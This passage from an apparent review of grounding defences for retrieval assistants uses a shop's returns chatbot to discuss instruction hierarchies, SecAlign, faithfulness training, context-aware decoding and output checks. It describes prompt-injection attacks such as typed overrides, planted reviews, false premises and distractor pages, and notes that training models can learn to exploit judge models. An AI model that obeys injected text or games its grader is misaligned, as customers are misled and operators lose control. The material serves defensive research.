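| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 98% | not tested | 54% | 47% | *Meta-SecAlign* |

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to a model with 70 billion parameters, and the search-based attack succeeded more than half the time, well above the low figures reported earlier. The model also became much less useful. Its success rate without any attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also found that both StruQ and SecAlign made models somewhat less useful, contrary to the original claims.

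Much of the damage arose because SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In ordinary use, the last instruction was often the user's request, and the model sometimes returned nothing. This is a concern for shops because a grounded assistant's prompt usually ends with the customer's question.

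Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the start of the data and uses example responses from the model itself rather than from an older one. On AgentDojo, the 70-billion-parameter model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and injections succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% with no defence. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time on each of the six injection benchmarks.

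Another worry is that a model might discard every imperative sentence in its passages and lose useful facts along with the injections. On a returns page, "Send the shoes back within 30 days" is both an order to the customer and the fact she asked about. The training seems to have had the opposite effect. When asked to rephrase imperative sentences without carrying them out, the undefended model did so correctly 19.8% of the time, and the Meta-SecAlign model 78.9%.

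All of this helps against the planted review. It does little against the typed override, because Meta-SecAlign assumes an honest user and leaves direct injection out of scope. Moving the customer's message into the data half of the prompt wouldn't be an easy fix, because a model trained to disregard requests there might also disregard her question. The full hierarchy has the advantage of letting the model answer her question and ignore the override, even when both are in the same message.

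### Putting the ranking in the prompt

An operator that rents its model can't retrain it, but can rewrite the system prompt. In prompt hardening, the operator adds text that states whose instructions take priority and tells the model to ignore attempts to change them. In a variant called the sandwich defence, the operator repeats the instruction after the untrusted text. If models favour the most recent instruction, as Ahmed and colleagues suggest, this repetition makes them more likely to follow the operator than the untrusted text.

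Hardening a prompt takes little effort and sometimes helps, but like the documents-only instruction, it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues tested it as a baseline, using a system message that listed four levels of priority with retrieved documents at the bottom. Their trained model did much better than a model given only the list, although adding the list to the trained model sometimes improved it further. Kaya and colleagues found that hardened prompts could stop chatbots from doing unauthorised tasks such as coding, but gave limited protection when an attacker tried to misuse the chatbot's tools.

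The benefit also depends on the model. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the sandwich made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After they had trained the model on the hierarchy, extra safeguards of this sort added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some made the model both less robust and less capable. Lei and colleagues' longer system prompts had similarly uneven effects.

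Ahmed and colleagues also rank sources without retraining the model, in the software that assembles the prompt. Their attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time with no defence and 11.3% of the time with the full system. That system also screened the user's message and the finished reply, so the drop can't be credited to the ranking alone.

### How well the ranking holds

In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples from nine tasks. Each task came in three versions. The first put everything into a single message to show whether the model could do the task. The second split compatible instructions across messages of different rank, and the third made the instructions conflict. For example, the system message asked for the verbs in the user's text while the user asked for a translation into Spanish.

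GPT-4o scored 91.9 on the plain version, 91.0 when the ranks agreed and 70.0 when they conflicted. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0 in the same three conditions. Llama could clearly do the tasks, so the conflict must have caused the drop. The best open model, Qwen-2, scored 47.8 under conflict.

Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o probably did best because OpenAI had trained it on the hierarchy. GPT-4o mini's results make that explanation harder to judge. OpenAI had said it used the hierarchy in this model too, and in *SecAlign*'s tests a simple override succeeded against it only 1% of the time. But it averaged 44.3 in IHEval when instructions conflicted, and scored zero when a tool's output contained an injected instruction. A model can apparently do well on one test of the hierarchy and badly on a similar one.

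Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models on simpler conflicts, such as incompatible formatting rules. Putting a rule in the system message did not reliably make it prevail over one in the user's message. The models also favoured certain kinds of rule wherever they appeared. If models tend to drop a grounding rule such as "answer only from the documents", putting it in the system message may not make them follow it.

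Those results describe models from 2024 or earlier, and training has improved since. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini against a second language model that wrote conflicting messages. The second model tested each message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it before submitting its best attempt, so the attacks got harder as GPT-5-Mini improved. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on an internal test of prompt injection against agents rose from 44% to 100%, but its score on a public one, CyberSecEval 2, rose only from 88% to 91%.

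The team also paid 127 people to attack the model by hand and keep revising their attacks. Those who succeeded on a given task shared a bounty, usually $510. They broke the original model on 36.2% of attempted tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). That is a large improvement, but a shop's customers can also make that many attempts.

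Chen and colleagues tested several commercial models for comparison in *Meta-SecAlign*, and the results depended heavily on the setting. On AgentDojo, which tests agents, injections succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.2% of cases and against Gemini 3 Pro in 2.3%. On SEP, which tests whether a model can process a text without obeying an instruction inside it, the rates were 52.6% for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. An assistant that only reads passages and answers questions is probably closer to SEP, so the low AgentDojo rates may not carry over to it.

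Attackers can also study the defence they face. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, found that stronger attacks could get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection when adapted to them. The 47% in the table fits this pattern, and *Meta-SecAlign* states that prompt injection is not solved.

It is less clear why the ranking fails. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give too much weight to the user's request, so that it dominates the system prompt. On that account, the ranking is present in the model, but the user's request overrides it.

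Another weakness is that the hierarchy ranks the returns page and the planted review equally, since both are retrieved text. If the review orders the model to use general knowledge, a well-trained model should ignore it. But the review could instead state that the shop has withdrawn its returns page. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that no message is inherently an instruction or data, because the same email can be mere information in one conversation and imply an order in another. The statement about the returns page could likewise be mere information or imply an order to stop using the page.

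*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five ranks, but these separate the platform, the developer and the user's settings, and put all data together at the bottom. They therefore don't place the shop's own pages above its customers' reviews. Adding ranks within the data could do this, but according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), current models learn fewer than five fixed ranks, and it's unclear whether they can generalise to many more.

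### Questions that carry no instruction

The main objection to this view is that a question can lead the model to answer from memory without telling it to do anything the operator has forbidden. When the customer asked about clearance goods, the shop's instruction was the only one, so the model had nothing to rank it against. The same is true when an attacker asks a question that makes the search miss or contains a false premise. If the objection is right, ranking instructions solves only the part of the problem in which instructions conflict.

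Defenders reply that the documents-only instruction forbids the answer whether the customer ordered the assistant to use its memory or only asked something that invited it to. Wallace and colleagues count the question about Navier–Stokes as misaligned although it contradicts no instruction, so their ranking was never limited to open contradictions.

Guo and colleagues' rule can produce the same reply if the clearance question is treated as a request for a number of days. If no passage gives one, none of the replies that the shop allows will satisfy the customer, so the rule drops his request and leaves the abstention. A developer could also train a model to reply this way. SecAlign's method needs only a prompt, a good response and a bad one. Here, the prompt would be the question with its three passages, the good response would be "I can't find a rule for clearance goods", and the bad response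 would be "14 days".

The reply is right about what the operator has forbidden, but the model must still work out that the passages don't contain the answer before it can conclude that no allowed response answers the question. Knowing that the shop outranks the customer doesn't help it do that. Unlike the question about fluids, the clearance question is also a proper one to ask a shop's assistant, so learning to help with aligned requests encourages a model to answer it.

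Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish failures of ranking from failures to follow an instruction at all, and they chose tasks that are easy apart from the conflict. They also wanted a short program to be able to mark every reply, because a model in training can learn to exploit a language model that acts as judge. A program can check whether a reply contains a banned word more easily than it can check whether the passages support every claim in a paragraph about returns.

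A program could check short answers during training. A developer might invent a shop with a 37-day limit, put that in the passages, and have the program look for the number in the answer. One group of tasks in *IH-Challenge* is fairly close to this, since the model has to find the latest city named in a message and repeat it in a fixed format. It is unclear whether such training would carry over to longer answers, but Guo and colleagues found that training on simple tasks improved behaviour on complicated ones, which is some reason for optimism.

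The training would also have to include questions that the passages do answer. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise needless refusals, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. An assistant trained only on unanswerable questions might learn to abstain on the question about the shoes too, even with the 30-day rule in its prompt.

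## The view that models must be made more faithful to their documents

The assistant may tell the customer with the shoes "14 days" even when the returns page is in the prompt and no instruction competes with the operator's. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict, a disagreement between the text in the prompt and what the model learned in training. On the faithfulness view, a grounding bypass is the same failure, triggered by an injected instruction. If the model is about equally likely to give either answer, almost any such instruction can change the result, and blocking one wording leaves the attacker many others.

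A little arithmetic shows why the starting gap matters. The model gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Treat each figure as a single token, suppose that no other answer is in the running, and let m be the score of "30 days" minus the score of "14 days". Then

P("30 days") = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose an attack adds 1.0 to the score of "14 days". If m was 0.5, the chance of "30 days" falls from 62% to 38%, and "14 days" becomes the more likely answer. If m was 3, the chance falls only from 95% to 88%. People who hold this view want to make m larger.

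### How often memory prevails over a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) built a test that many later studies have copied. They took questions that a model could answer correctly from a passage, replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, and asked again. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked who the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

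They measured this with a memorization ratio,

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. A model that always followed the passage would score zero. The ratio leaves out replies that match neither answer, which were common.

A model trained on Natural Questions went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news did so up to 75% of the time. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the rate rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Training on poorer search results also raised the rate, presumably because a model that keeps seeing irrelevant passages learns to answer without using the passages.

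Later studies disagreed about how serious this was. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) describes work in which models given several passages by a good retriever relied almost entirely on them. It also describes the objection that the test's name swaps can make a passage incoherent, which may give the model reason to distrust it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single passage at least 94% of the time, however certain they were of their own answer.

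The best evidence that the choice between memory and document can be close comes from *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). Fouilhé, Asher and Muller gave 31 models short false statements, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked about the same fact. Changing only the wording of the question could change the share of memory answers by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the short statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow it, by a median of 19 points.

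Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted other text between the false statement and the question. In one family of models, a list of true statements about other countries' capitals made the models less likely to follow the false statement, and longer lists had a larger effect. The list contained no instructions and didn't mention the country in question. An attacker might get a similar effect at the shop by planting accurate pages about other shops' return periods, which a filter for suspicious commands would not remove. This is a guess based on models much weaker than current ones, but it would be easy to test.

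So the gap seems narrow for terse passages and wide for fluent ones that include an explanation. A shop's documents include both kinds, and the 30-day rule could be in a full paragraph or a single table cell.

Even so, Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in documents from real searches. Augenstein also reports that larger models are on average better at using context, which is hard to reconcile with the results on size above. But an attacker needs only one question on which the shop's rule differs from the usual one.

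### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for where in a model the answer from memory conflicts with the answer from the prompt. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, the wrong capital for a country, asked it for the capital, and switched off parts of the network to see how the probability of its answer changed.

They found three stages. Suppose the false statement is that the capital of France is Rome. First, early layers add detail to the model's representations of "France" and "Rome". Information about the question then moves to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Finally, in the later layers, attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, bring the answer to that last position. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads. Some of the later ones,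 which the team called memory heads, draw "Paris" from what the model associates with France. Others, called context heads, copy "Rome" from the statement. The conflict arises where their outputs merge.

If that account is right, removing the heads that favour one source should make models answer from the other, and it largely did. Across eight models, the average share of answers taken from the false statement rose from 50.3% to 88.8% when the team removed heads that favoured memory. Removing heads that favoured context raised memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. The even split at the start is an average, so it doesn't show that memory and context were closely matched in each answer.

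Another of their experiments is relevant to the false-premise attack, in which a customer asks whether Sundays count towards her "14-day" return period. When the team gave GPT-2 XL a true statement alongside the false one, it chose the answer that agreed with its memory 97.6% of the time, and it did so by copying that answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. A customer who writes "14-day" similarly gives the model a copy of its own remembered figure. A premise in a question isn't the same as a separate statement, but this experiment comes closer to measuring the attack than anything in the work on injection.

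*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that an operator with access to the model's parameters could solve the problem by removing the memory heads. It found that memory and context are superposed, so one head can carry both. As Fouilhé and colleagues describe the results, the combined effect of several interventions isn't simply the sum of their separate effects, and heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. For example, a head that favours memory when the passage is one blunt sentence may favour the passage when it is a paragraph.

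This weakens any fix aimed at single heads, particularly against an attacker. He can change the conflict that the operator used to choose which heads to remove by rewording his message or adding text around the returns page. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts* proposes a method that accounts for the overlap and reports much better results than earlier methods, so the finding doesn't rule out working on a model's internals.

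### Training that weakens or strengthens reliance on passages

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made models more faithful to their documents only at first. When passages conflicted with memory, models came to rely on the passages more, then less as the tuning went on, even though much of what the tuning teaches is following the user's text. The decline began early, and Goyal and colleagues note that scores on standard benchmarks kept rising throughout, so a developer who watched only those scores would have continued tuning.

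One likely reason is the choice of tuning examples. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found a similar loss when they put prompts into the chat format, with its role tags. In the three tuning datasets they examined, few examples had answers that depended on text supplied by the user, so models could learn to give that text less weight. They marked the examples that did depend on it with a special token, and adding the token to a later prompt made the model pay more attention to the user's text. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, also found that models trained on examples with supporting text relied more on such text and less on memory.

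The effect of tuning varies, however. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared tuned and untuned models from three families. The tuned models rejected short false statements more often, but the difference nearly vanished with coherent passages, which both kinds followed at least 88% of the time. The paper treats the rejections as sensible, because the statements were false and came with no support. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, training after the initial stage lowered answers from memory by an average of 12.7 points in the Qwen3 models and raised them by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. So an operator can't assume a newer or more thoroughly tuned model will follow its passages.

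Training models on conflicts between documents and memory can work very well. Longpre and colleagues added training passages with substituted answers, which cut the memorization ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers. Reading comprehension also improved, with accuracy on unaltered news questions rising from 21.4% to 25.8%. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses the same kind of substitution to build a large training dataset.

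Training a model to be more faithful to its documents can weaken its other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on supplied text made it more faithful but reduced its instruction-following score by 37.9%. This matters for a grounded assistant because abstaining also depends on following an instruction. A shop's assistant could become better at keeping to the returns page but worse at abstaining when the page has no answer.

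### Context-aware decoding

An operator can also change how the model chooses each token without changing its parameters. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) starts from an example in which a model from Meta's LLaMA family receives a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers "Two" when asked how many times Argentina has won.

Their method, context-aware decoding, calculates the score of every possible next token twice, with the documents in the prompt and without them. It then combines the results:

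adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with documents − a × score without documents

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Here is the shoe question with invented scores and a = 0.5.

| | "30 days" | "14 days" | Chance of "30 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without documents | 0.5 | 2.6 | 11% |
| Score with documents | 2.0 | 2.4 | 40% |
| Adjusted score | 2.75 | 2.30 | 61% |

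For "30 days" the sum is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, and for "14 days" it is 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 2.6 = 2.30. The documents had raised the score of "30 days" by 1.5 and lowered that of "14 days" by 0.2, but "14 days" still scored higher. The method adds half of each change again, which puts "30 days" ahead.

Shi and colleagues, using a = 1, raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B from 9.6% to 37.7% on a set of questions with substituted answers, though the model still got most of them wrong. Among OPT models, the gain on these questions increased with size, which fits the finding that larger models rely more on memory. The largest FLAN-T5, which was already instruction-tuned, started at 73.0% and gained only about four points.

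Results on newer models are less encouraging. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, tested context-aware decoding on Llama 3.1 8B with four benchmarks. The method raised three scores by 1.7 to 4.8 points and lowered the fourth by 5.4. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) found that, on the same model, the method reduced exact-match accuracy from 49.0% to 38.1% on single-step questions from ConFiQA, a benchmark of deliberately false passages. Augenstein's group compared a wide range of techniques for getting models to use context and found that none was clearly best.

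The method also roughly doubles the computation needed to generate a reply. It requires the score of every candidate token, so a company that rents its model and receives only finished text can't use it.

### Why the correction does not produce abstention

The passages answer the returns question but not the clearance question, where the correction has no difference to amplify. Shi and colleagues note that if the documents don't change the model's probabilities, the method doesn't change them either, whatever the value of a. Suppose "14 days" scores 2.6 for clearance goods both with and without the passages. The adjusted score is 1.5 × 2.6 − 0.5 × 2.6, which is still 2.6. If "14 days" was the most likely answer before the correction, it still is.

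The documents-only instruction tells the model to abstain, but if it is in both prompts, the correction can make abstaining less likely. Suppose that, with the three unhelpful passages, abstaining scores 2.5 and "14 days" scores 2.2. With no passages, the instruction to abstain applies even more clearly, so abstaining scores 3.5 and "14 days" scores 2.0. The adjusted scores are then 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.0 for abstaining and 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.3 for "14 days". The correction lowers the chance of abstaining from 57% to 43%.

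These scores are invented too, but *Lost in Contrast* (2026) found the same problem in models that answer questions about images. The usual correction subtracts scores for a reference condition from scores for the real image, and models using its plain form almost never abstained. When both prompts included an instruction to abstain, the subtraction removed abstentions that the model should have kept. Leaving the instruction out of the reference prompt would avoid subtracting its effect, at least in the arithmetic.

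A fixed value of *a* also causes problems when the search results are poor. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that a simple version of the correction performed well with good search results but deteriorated badly as the results got worse.

*Accept or Repair* (2026) applies the correction more selectively, keeping the model's initial answer if the passage supports it and attempting a repair only if not. It also runs the question without the passage to get the model's answer from memory, then rejects any repair that repeats this answer when the passage favours another. For the shoes, this rule amounts to a ban on "14 days". For clearance goods, the passages favour no number, so the rule wouldn't apply.

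### Methods that look for the conflict first

Several recent methods try to locate conflicts between the model's memory and the documents before they intervene. The case for this comes from an error analysis in *FaithfulRAG*. Zhang and colleagues separated errors in which the model answered from memory despite the passage from errors in which it set its memory aside but used the wrong information from the passage. They tested ordinary retrieval, a prompt that stresses faithfulness, and a decoding method related to the one above.

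| Method | MuSiQue: insisted on memory | MuSiQue: misread passage | SQuAD: insisted on memory | SQuAD: misread passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Faithful prompt | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Faithful decoding | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Faithful decoding did worse than ordinary retrieval on both datasets when both kinds of error were counted. It mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. The shop's assistant would no longer tell the customer "14 days" from memory, but it might give her a number from the paragraph on exchanges.

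FaithfulRAG therefore first has the model write out what it knows. The model lists the knowledge the question calls for, turns the list into a short passage, and extracts individual facts from it. A search step then picks the chunks of retrieved text closest to these facts, where any disagreement should be. The model answers from those chunks, judges whether the answer is reliable and complete, and brings in more of the original text if it isn't. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on SQuAD questions with conflicting passages from 69.5% to 86.3%, and on FaithEval, whose conflicts lie in chains of reasoning, from 63.3% to 79.8%.

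A second test didn't fully reproduce those gains. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, which shares an author with *FaithfulRAG*, reports an exact-match score of 49.1% for FaithfulRAG on FaithEval with the same model, below the 53.1% for simply supplying the passage. Exact match can penalise a longer correct answer, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

ProbeRAG, the method in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, uses a model's hidden states to detect when retrieved text conflicts with the model's memory. GPT-4o first splits the retrieved text into single statements, and a similarity search keeps the ones closest to the question. The system runs each statement through the model and records its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the statement partway through the network. A small classifier called a probe then uses the hidden state to predict whether the statement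 conflicts with the model's memory. The team trained the probe on MQuAKE, a dataset of facts in original and altered versions, after finding that the hidden states for the two versions formed separate clusters.

ProbeRAG puts tags around the statements that the probe flags and fine-tunes the model to attend to them. The training loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_CE + λ L_Attn

where L_CE is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong next token, L_Attn is a penalty that grows when later tokens pay little attention to the tagged text, and λ sets the balance between them. If it works at the shop, the probe flags "30 days" because the model remembers 14, and the training makes that statement hard to overlook.

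With Llama 3.1 8B, exact-match accuracy rose from 49.0% to 91.7% on single-step ConFiQA questions and from 22.5% to 87.7% on questions with several false facts in a chain. The team also used ConFiQA in training, so the smaller gain on SQuAD, from 46.0% to 53.3%, may better indicate performance on unfamiliar documents.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, give the model three numbers along with its prompt. The first measures whether the question and the passage share a topic, the second measures factual consistency, and the third estimates whether the model could answer from memory. The team trained two encoders on Wikidata facts, along with paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences, to separate topic from factual consistency. A small network turns the three numbers into an extra input for the model, and the added parts amount to 0.3% of its parameters.

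The system, called TCR, detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for prompting. F1 combines the share of conflicts found with the share of flagged conflicts that were real. TCR also recovered from gaps in the model's knowledge 21.4 points more often, and misleading passages overrode the model 29.3 points less often.

That last figure is an improvement only for an operator who sometimes wants the model's memory to override the documents. TCR is designed to balance the two sources, but the shop's instruction is to answer only from the documents. If the model has high confidence in 14 days and the passage gives 30, a system trained to resist misleading passages might well answer 14.

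Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) study a different approach in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which turns each retrieved passage into a small set of extra parameters and adds them to the model. On its own, this didn't consistently beat putting the text in the prompt. Doing both gave the best overall results, and adding the parameters made models more faithful to the passages when these conflicted with the models' memory. The approach would make the shop's documents harder to maintain, because someone who edited the returns page would also have to regenerate its parameters.

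### Against someone who wants a memory answer

The experiments on FaithfulRAG, ProbeRAG and TCR didn't include an attacker trying to make the model answer from memory. They tested altered facts, faulty reasoning and irrelevant passages, all prepared without regard to the defence. When *Seeing through the Conflict* added distractors at a rate of 30%, which don't tell the model to stop reading the documents, TCR lost 7.2 points of accuracy while prompting lost 18.4.

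Using the same invented scores for the shoes, suppose a typed override adds 1.0 to the score for "14 days" whether or not the documents are present. Ordinary decoding now gives "30 days" a 20% chance, and context-aware decoding raises it to 37%. The override appears in the prompts with and without the documents, so the subtraction keeps its effect from growing.

A planted review appears only in the prompt that includes the documents. If it also adds 1.0 to "14 days", the correction raises that to 1.5, and the chance of "30 days" is just 26%. The method strengthens the documents' net effect. If the review added 2.0, it would outweigh the returns page, and the correction would make "30 days" slightly less likely than ordinary decoding does. A typed order to ignore the documents could behave the same way, because it may have little effect in the prompt without documents.

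ProbeRAG might do better against the review. The probe would probably flag the 30-day rule but not the review, because a line saying that general knowledge is the best guide doesn't contradict any fact the model remembers. But GPT-4o reads the review before the probe does, as the model itself does in FaithfulRAG, and an instruction in the review could take effect then. The probe would also flag a fake page offering 90 days, and the page would get extra attention. Any method that gives more weight to text that contradicts the model's memory carries this danger.

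*Seeing through the Conflict* does offer a guarantee of sorts, a limit on how much poor retrieval can raise the error rate:

increase in errors ≤ ρα + β[ρ(1 − α) + (1 − ρ)γ]

Here ρ is the chance that retrieval is noisy, α the chance that the detector misses the noise, γ the chance of a false alarm, and β the error rate after an alarm. With ρ = 0.1, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, errors rise by at most 3.3 percentage points. The proof assumes that these rates are the same for every question. But an attacker can choose a question for which his document is always retrieved and the detector usually misses it. If ρ = 1 and α = 0.9 for that question, the limit rises to 91 points.

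Faithfulness training can still help against attacks. A model with a larger m can withstand a larger push, and the fall in the memorization ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% suggests that training can raise m substantially. Nobody in this line of work has measured how much an attacker's text can lower it again. The test would need only a model before and after such training, a set of altered passages, and the overrides and planted reviews that researchers already use to study injection. It would have to count memory answers separately from refusals and other errors.

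## The view that grounding must be enforced outside the model

Training a model to rank instructions or to follow its passages only makes "14 days" less likely. On the third view, the shop should put ordinary software between the model and the customer, with a rule such as

deliver r, if check(r, D_k) = pass

deliver a stock abstention, otherwise.

The right message can lead a model to ignore the documents-only instruction, but it can't override this rule, because the program takes no instructions from the customer's message or the reply. An attacker can change the reply, r, but it still has to pass the check. The approach also suits a shop that rents its model, since the shop still controls everything around the model.

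The weak point is the check. Deciding whether a paragraph supports a sentence takes some understanding of language, so the check usually contains another model, which also makes mistakes. The protection the rule gives depends on how often those mistakes happen and whether an attacker can cause them.

### Before the model answers

The earliest controls act on the question. A scope classifier decides whether the assistant should handle or refuse a message. Shih and Kang (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism*, describe one in an assistant for visitors to Hsinchu, Taiwan. A language model classifies each message as being about tourism, the assistant itself or something else, and the assistant refuses messages in the last group.

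The Hsinchu assistant then compares the question with the passages that the search returned, using cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = **q** · **d** / (|**q**| |**d**|)

This score is the dot product that retrievers use, divided by the lengths of the two vectors so it can't exceed 1. If no passage scores at least 0.70, the assistant asks the visitor to clarify. It also blocks messages that contain known attack phrases or text that looks encoded.

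At the shop, the classifier would stop the wedding toast. The threshold would do little to block questions about returning clearance goods, because they are very similar to a page about returns, even one that never mentions clearance. Raising the threshold would also block some oddly worded questions that the page does answer. Another operator cannot simply copy the 0.70 threshold, because different embedding models (the programs that produce the vectors) spread their scores differently.

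Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Shih and Kang found that placing harmless tourist trivia before an encoded instruction could get the message past the gate, because the message as a whole closely resembled the tourism passages. The exam questions that Lei and colleagues disguised as routine work would probably get past many scope classifiers for a similar reason.

A better test for clearance goods is whether the passages contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so an operator can apply it to live questions. None of the three passages gives a period for clearance goods, so the context is insufficient, and the software can abstain before the model writes anything.

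Under the definition, a passage isn't sufficient if the reader has to guess the answer. For example, a passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient for a question about where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for a question about which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the passage adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

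Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts, then asked models to do the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, and FLAMe, a smaller model, agreed 87.8% of the time. With only 115 pairs, the true figures could easily be a few points higher or lower.

The same experiments show why an operator might want such a test. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no passages and on only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Many of the passages didn't contain the answer, but the models seem to have become more likely to answer just because the prompt contained text.

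Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining every time the context is insufficient, because models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in its answer, using a logistic regression to estimate the chance of an error:

P(error) = σ(w₀ + w₁s + w₂p)

Here, s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, p is the model's reported probability of being right, and the weights w come from past examples. The software abstains when the estimate is too high. This raised the share of its given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

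Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence is sensible for an operator who only wants correct answers, but it suits a documents-only shop badly. Joren and colleagues think that most of the correct answers from insufficient contexts came from knowledge the models already had, so the shop would count them as answers from memory. A model that strongly associates returns with 14 days may report high confidence about clearance goods, and the combined score could then let the answer through. The shop would do better to use the sufficiency label alone and accept losing some useful replies.

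Some of those replies would be legitimate. The team also found that the correct answers from insufficient contexts included lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, correct readings of ambiguous questions, and cases where the labelling model had made a mistake.

A sufficiency test doesn't protect the woman with the shoes. The passages retrieved for her question include the 30-day rule, so they pass the test, but the model can still answer "14 days". The fake page with the 90-day rule would also pass, because the definition allows a sufficient context to contain a wrong answer. If the search returns both the fake page and the real one, the test may treat the context as contradictory and therefore insufficient. The assistant would then decline to answer, which is better than making her a false promise.

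### Restricting what the model can write

An operator can also stop the model from composing the answer. In a quotation-only design, the model selects text from the retrieved passage and the program shows it to the customer word for word. The program can easily confirm that the quotation is genuine by searching the passage for the same string.

Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, used this test when they had GPT-4o write questions about sentences from Wikipedia and copy out the answers. They kept an answer only if it appeared word for word in the original sentence. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so an injected instruction can't influence it. In the shop example, the test stops "14 days" from reaching the customer if it appears nowhere in the three passages.

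A template goes further. The shop writes "You have [number] days to return [item]" in advance and keeps the numbers in a table. The model only identifies the item, and the program looks up the number.

These designs check that quotations are genuine, but the model still chooses what to quote. Suppose a customer asks about returns, and the paragraph on exchanges says that customers have 14 days to exchange shoes for another size. A model that remembers 14 days as the usual return period might quote that sentence. The program would confirm that the quotation is genuine, and the customer would receive a true statement that doesn't answer the question. A quotation from a planted review would also pass this check.

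Quotation is awkward in ordinary use as well. If a customer bought shoes on 3 March and asks for the last day to return them, the model has to calculate the date because it isn't on the page. Operators who want the model to write freely have to check what it writes.

### Checking the finished answer

A reply often mixes supported and unsupported statements. Splunk, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, describes an assistant asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The retrieved document gives the tower's location and designer. The assistant repeats these, then adds the completion date and some visitor statistics from its training. A check that can only accept or reject the whole reply would either let the additions through or discard the supported statements too.

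Most groundedness checks therefore take the reply apart. *MiniCheck* (2024) treats each sentence as a claim c and compares it with each document D_j separately. A small model M gives a score, which the software turns into 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, and the claim passes if any one document supports it:

supported(c) = max_j M(D_j, c)

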